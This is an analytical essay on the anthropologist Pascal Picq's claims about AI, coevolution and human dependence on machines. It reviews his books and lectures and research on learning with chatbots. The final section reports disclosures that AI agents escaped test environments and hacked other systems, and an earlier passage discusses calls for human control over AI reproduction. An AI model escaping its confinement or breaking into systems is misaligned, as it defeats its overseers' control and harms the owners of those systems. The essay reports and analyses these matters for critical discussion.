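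Picq's version applies Warwick's phrase to people who refuse AI instead of people who refuse implants. Almost everyone refuses implants, since they require surgery on a healthy body, whereas refusing AI might mean keeping a chatbot out of a school or turning down a program at work. Anyone who refuses software can also start using it the next week, so the supposed inferiority need not last. Warwick was predicting a split in the human species, but Picq's version is closer to a warning about falling behind, which suits a book on AI and a company that sells software.

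Warwick's biology was poor in any case, because implants are not inherited. The children of two people with electrodes in their arms are born without any. A lasting subspecies would need some barrier to breeding between people with implants and people without them, or a rule for passing the technology on, like the one Rainey imagines.

Picq objects, "I don't think he really understands how intelligent chimpanzees are." The insult depends on seeing chimpanzees as humans who failed to advance, a view Picq has long rejected. Chimpanzees also do some things very well. At Kyoto University, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu could glance at numerals on a screen for a fraction of a second and then touch their positions in order. He was more accurate than students who took the same test, though people later caught up with practice.

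This responds to the insult but not to the threat. In an interview with Inf'OGM, a French site that follows genetic engineering, the group Pièces et main d'œuvre paraphrases Warwick as saying that nobody will have to augment themselves, but that those who don't will form a subspecies. The group adds that everyone knows what happens to subspecies. Chimpanzees' intelligence has not stopped people from cutting down their forests. The group adopted the name in defiance, and in September 2017 it published a *Manifesto of the Chimpanzees of the Future* against transhumanism. Picq, whose book with the same phrase in its title came out about sixteen months later, wants people to live with the machines that the group wants to destroy.

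### Where Picq puts the danger

Picq ends the interview with his central claim, that the threat "will not come from the machines but from how we interact with them". He warns that if machines replace people's physical and mental abilities, humans will end up as their slaves (the Planet of the Apes syndrome again) and "humankind's days will be numbered". He expects a better age to begin if people coevolve intelligently with machines and with animals.

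Anna's case shows where Picq is right. As long as she checks every sentence, her corrections push the program towards good French. If she starts accepting whatever the program writes, she loses her own skill and the program loses its best source of correction. This harm to both is a stronger argument against passivity than anything in *Planet of the Apes*.

But "we" leaves out the manufacturer. A company decides whether its program indicates when its output is uncertain, whether it prompts Anna to check a difficult passage, and whether she can switch it off. These choices heavily influence how people interact with a machine. Picq had blamed human passivity before Dassault Systèmes interviewed him, so there is no reason to think he invented the argument to please the company. Still, a software company can comfortably publish this claim because it places the responsibility on users.

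The claim also conflicts with his artificial Darwinism. If programs did reproduce and compete outside anyone's control, selection would favour whatever helped them spread, and the danger would come partly from the machines. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the standard of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. They fear ecosystem scenarios most. In a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, they call for absolute, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in July 2026 with an article titled "Domesticated, not feral", according to *Is evolvable AI a threat?* on prior probability. Its subtitle describes such AI as "not yet" a Darwinian threat.

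Boudry's title fits most present AI, which companies build, copy and withdraw as they choose. On that view, Picq is right to look at people first but wrong to describe the digital world as Darwinian in the way wild nature is. If the "ecosystem" scenario came about, his description would be right, but his reassurance about machines would no longer hold.

Coevolution also doesn't have to benefit both sides. Picq chose the example of the orchid and the butterfly, which help each other, but cuckoos also coevolve with the birds whose nests they exploit. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, in *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), counts growing human dependence on AI among the early signs that humans and AI could become a single evolutionary unit. Rainey compares such a merger with the origin of complex cells, when one microbe came to live inside another. The host's line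 gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the guest became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey argues that humans could end up as the mitochondria, and that having invented AI would not protect them. This is speculation about a distant possibility, but it shows how much depends on coevolving "intelligently", as Picq puts it, and he does not explain in the interview how people would do that.

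### The 2019 book and other appearances to 2022

*L'Intelligence artificielle et les chimpanzés du futur* appeared in early 2019. Its French subtitle, *Pour une anthropologie des intelligences*, uses the plural, while Odile Jacob's English page uses the singular, "For an Anthropology of Intelligence". The plural reflects Picq's proposal to study human, animal and artificial intelligence together as different kinds, without ranking them on one scale. In the interview, he had called the age he hopes for "the anthropological age of intelligence".

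The abstract of a later lecture in Nantes, *L'IA et le nouvel âge des intelligences*, gives the reasoning. People should stop looking for intelligence on other planets and recognise the many kinds on Earth. The human brain is above all a social brain, made for exchange with other intelligences, and the story of how humans became human should be retold to include those exchanges.

This is a useful correction to the habit of asking whether a machine is as clever as a person, as if intelligence had a single scale. A chimpanzee, a chess program and a translator are good at different things. But we still need to compare people and machines on particular tasks. Anna's employer will want to know whether she or the program translates contracts better, and that question will have an answer. A machine could also overtake people at one task after another, and they would take little comfort from its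 having a different kind of intelligence.

Picq continued to speak and publish on wider subjects. A speaker list dated 19 November 2019 on the site Hiram.be (2019) includes him alongside Joël de Rosnay, a scientist and futurist, and the philosopher Karine Safa. The same year, Flammarion published Picq's *Sapiens face à sapiens*, a history of the human species. According to the publisher's text, the more successful a species is, the more it must adapt to the consequences of its success. The text mentions the digital revolution alongside pollution, crowded cities and ruined ecosystems. Coevolution appears twice in the table of contents, but no chapter title mentions AI.

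## What Picq has said since generative AI arrived

When ChatGPT appeared, Picq's book on the chimpanzees of the future was almost four years old. In October 2024 he published another book on AI, *L'IA, le philosophe et l'anthropologue* ("AI, the philosopher and the anthropologist"). According to Odile Jacob's gift-book catalogue, *Des livres à offrir*, it has 352 pages and the subtitle "Klara, Raphaël et Pascal". The three names suggest a conversation between an AI, a philosopher and Picq himself. He had written his 2018 book on transhumanism as a conversation with a lycée pupil.

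### The Nantes lecture

Nantes University put a recording of Picq's lecture *L'IA et le nouvel âge des intelligences* ("AI and the new age of intelligences") online with an abstract and a short biography, but no date. The biography describes Picq as a former researcher at the Collège de France, while Dassault Systèmes introduced him as an associate professor there in a 2018 interview, so the lecture is probably more recent than the interview. It could still be older than ChatGPT, which the abstract doesn't mention.

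Picq begins the abstract by rejecting the idea that *Homo sapiens* dominates the history of life through its intelligence. There are good reasons to doubt it. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and died out, and *Homo sapiens* was scarce for most of its roughly 300,000 years. Its population grew rapidly only after people began to farm. Picq can therefore deny that a superior brain was enough on its own. But intelligence still brings power, because the knowledge that people shared and handed down eventually gave them control over other species, which is why apes are losing their forests.

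Picq also says that the human brain is above all a social brain. In the 1990s the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared primate species and found that those with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. He argued that keeping track of allies and rivals had favoured bigger brains. Alex DeCasien and colleagues (2017) later compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Finding scattered, seasonal fruit may have demanded as much thought as handling quarrels. "Above all" is therefore too strong, though people clearly learn most of what they know from one another.

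According to the abstract, this brain exists to exchange with "other intelligences". That goes further than Dunbar's primate research, which counted members of an animal's own group. ELIZA, a program written in the 1960s by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, offers some evidence for the wider claim. It mostly turned a user's sentences back into questions, and Weizenbaum was alarmed at how readily people confided in it. People will treat even a very simple program as a partner in conversation, though that doesn't mean the conversation is good for them.

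The abstract then has two questions. What happens to people's thinking when they submit to networks and "attention algorithms", and what happens to their relations with each other? Attention algorithms are programs that choose the next post or video so as to keep someone watching. (The "attention" inside a language model is something else, a calculation of how much each earlier word matters for the next one.)

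An experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) gives part of an answer. They paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Those who did so spent more time with friends and family, which supports Picq's fear that the platform takes time people would otherwise spend together. They also knew less about the news and reported being only slightly happier. After the experiment ended, they used Facebook less than before, so people were able to cut back.

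Picq's old argument about voluntary servitude fits social media feeds better than it fit robots, because the company that runs a feed acts as the master. It sells advertising, so it wants people to keep scrolling and adjusts its software until they do.

The argument about the social brain would fit chatbots even better than feeds. A feed mostly shows people what other people have made, whereas a chatbot can replace the other person. A lonely student could ask a chatbot for advice every evening and never ring a friend. The abstract does not discuss this case, even though it most clearly separates generative AI from what came before.

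The abstract ends with the diversity of human intelligences, meaning the differences among people as well as between people and other minds. Picq had earlier mostly compared humans, apes and machines, as if each had a single kind of intelligence. La Grande Conversation's *Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) is a discussion with Henri Verdier, who spent years as France's ambassador for digital affairs. Another speaker points out that the term "artificial intelligence" implies one human intelligence and one machine intelligence. Picq avoids that assumption by using the plural. The distinction is also useful in practice because the same program may help a child who struggles to read but tempt a fluent reader to stop reading.

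### Fire and "very uncertain" mastery

On 19 November 2024 Picq appeared at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. According to CERN's *Danser avec l'Évolution* (2024), the evening was a danced lecture on human origins, the body and love, created by Picq and the choreographer Michel Hallet Eghayan. Picq and the physicist Leïla Haegel were then to discuss the links between humanity and the universe. The event was not about AI.

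In Picq's biography for the evening, on CERN's *Découvrez les intervenants* (2024), his interests extend from the mastery of fire to the "maîtrise très incertaine" ("very uncertain mastery") of artificial intelligences. The biography is in the third person, so the phrase may be Picq's or an organiser's.

The comparison with fire is good up to a point. Early humans probably took fire from natural blazes long before they could light one, and they learned to manage it without understanding combustion. Engineers likewise build language models without being able to explain most of what happens inside them. Fire also changed the people who used it, because cooked food is easier to chew and digest, and Picq would count that as coevolution. But fire burns as it did a million years ago, so each generation could rely on what the last had learned. AI systems change within months, so a lesson about one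 may not hold for the next.

"Maîtrise" can mean either skill in using something or control over it. Picq's warnings about laziness mostly concern how people use machines. Doubt about control is more serious, and closer to his 2017 remark about a digital space slipping out of human control than to the reassurance he gave Dassault Systèmes a year later.

### Old and new statements compared

Most of the vocabulary in the Nantes abstract predates ChatGPT. The "anthropology of intelligences" was in the subtitle of the 2019 book, and the "new age of humanity" was the title of the 2018 one. Picq has also announced this new age more than once. In the 2017 book he wrote that a new phase of human evolution had just begun, in the 2018 interview he said that a third coevolution was about to start, and in the Nantes abstract people have already entered the new age. Someone who read only the abstract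 might think that chatbots had brought it about.

Picq's main question has shifted from what people should do to how they should understand their past, while his vocabulary has changed less. In a line that Pièces et main d'œuvre copied from the 2017 book, he says its central subject is how to learn to live with artificial intelligences and secure a better future. In the Nantes abstract, the question is how to rethink human evolution in the light of animal and artificial intelligences.

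Picq still fears passivity, but his focus has changed. In 2017, according to Revue Politique et Parlementaire, he feared "intellectual and physical laziness" among people whom machines served too well. In the Nantes abstract, he worries about how networks influence thought and human relations. The abstract omits physical decline and adds attention algorithms.

The Nantes abstract and the CERN biography also do not mention jobs, redistribution, strong AI, schools, regulation or elections. Picq's 2017 book discussed how digital technology was unsettling societies built on work and wages, and it considered an income for everyone. The omissions are weak evidence that he has dropped these subjects, because the abstract is only a little over a hundred words long. According to CERN, he still advises companies on the human side of their transformations, so he probably still talks about work.

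Generative AI gives Picq a reason to revise one part of his account. In 2018 he told Dassault Systèmes that robotics draws on how children learn to talk and walk between the ages of two and four. (Most children start walking soon after their first birthday.) He added that self-driving cars use algorithms inspired by swarms, schools of fish and flocks of birds.

Engineers train a language model, by contrast, to predict the next piece of text across a vast quantity of writing, most of which people produced for one another. Because it has learned from this record of human exchange, it is much closer to the social brain than a swarm is. Its intelligence derives partly from ours, whereas an octopus's developed separately. The Nantes abstract doesn't take account of this derivation, which an anthropology that treats human and artificial intelligence as different kinds needs to do.

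The changes that do appear could easily be due to differences in audience. Picq spoke to a software company's interviewer about platforms and new ecosystems of firms, and to a university audience about thinking and relationships. Worry about attention algorithms was also common before 2022, so he may have added them to his argument for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. The fairest comparison would be between his 2019 and 2024 books, which have the same publisher and general readership. Judging by the shorter statements alone, his views more likely stayed the same than changed.

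### Whether relying on AI weakens people

Researchers have begun to test, especially in schools, Picq's claim that people who hand their mental work to machines become weaker. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (November 2026) reports on a Stanford review of this research, which found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

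An experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) shows how the difference can arise. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with neither. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those with no AI, but 17 per cent worse in an exam taken without it. Pupils with the hinting version did better still in practice, and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

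These results support Picq's distinction between active and passive use. They don't show people losing abilities they already had, which is what the Planet of the Apes syndrome is about. A pupil who copies an answer has failed to learn something new. The results also cover only a few weeks of schoolwork, so they can't show what happens to a society over decades.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing Picq's claim by studying experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. When the doctors worked without AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

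The best-known evidence, the MIT preprint *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, is weaker. La Grande Conversation's 2026 discussion links to it, and one speaker there warns that people become dependent on technology. For the preprint, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, and recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions.

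But less activity during an easier task isn't damage, just as taking a lift doesn't injure the legs. Only 18 people came back for a last session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tool tried it, so the study shows little about lasting effects. In the same discussion, Verdier points out that learning to read also changes the brain, by connecting areas for vision and hearing, so a technique can alter the brain and leave people more capable.

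### AI agents outside their test environments

Picq has also long claimed that the threat comes from how people interact with machines, not from the machines themselves. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments, which should isolate them, and hacked other systems. An agent is a program that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in many steps.

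If Picq means that the danger lies in users' laziness, these incidents are evidence against his view. The software acted outside the environment its makers wanted to confine it to, and a fit, well-read and alert public would have made no difference.

He could answer that "we" includes the engineers who built the agents, gave them their tasks and relied on barriers that failed. This is fair, and it explains why the Commission would investigate companies rather than programs. But an investigator can trace almost any accident with a machine back to somebody's decision, so on this reading the claim can hardly be wrong and gives little guidance. Engineers still need to study what agents do, whoever is responsible for them.

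The disclosures don't establish that the agents wanted freedom or power, since a program may leave its test environment just to finish its task. They also don't confirm Picq's "Darwinian digital space", because breaking into another system isn't the same as reproducing.

The Commission's plan is also not a finding that either company broke the law. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the EU's AI Act. If they are right, the Act would not apply to the engineers at the point where their interaction with the machines went wrong.
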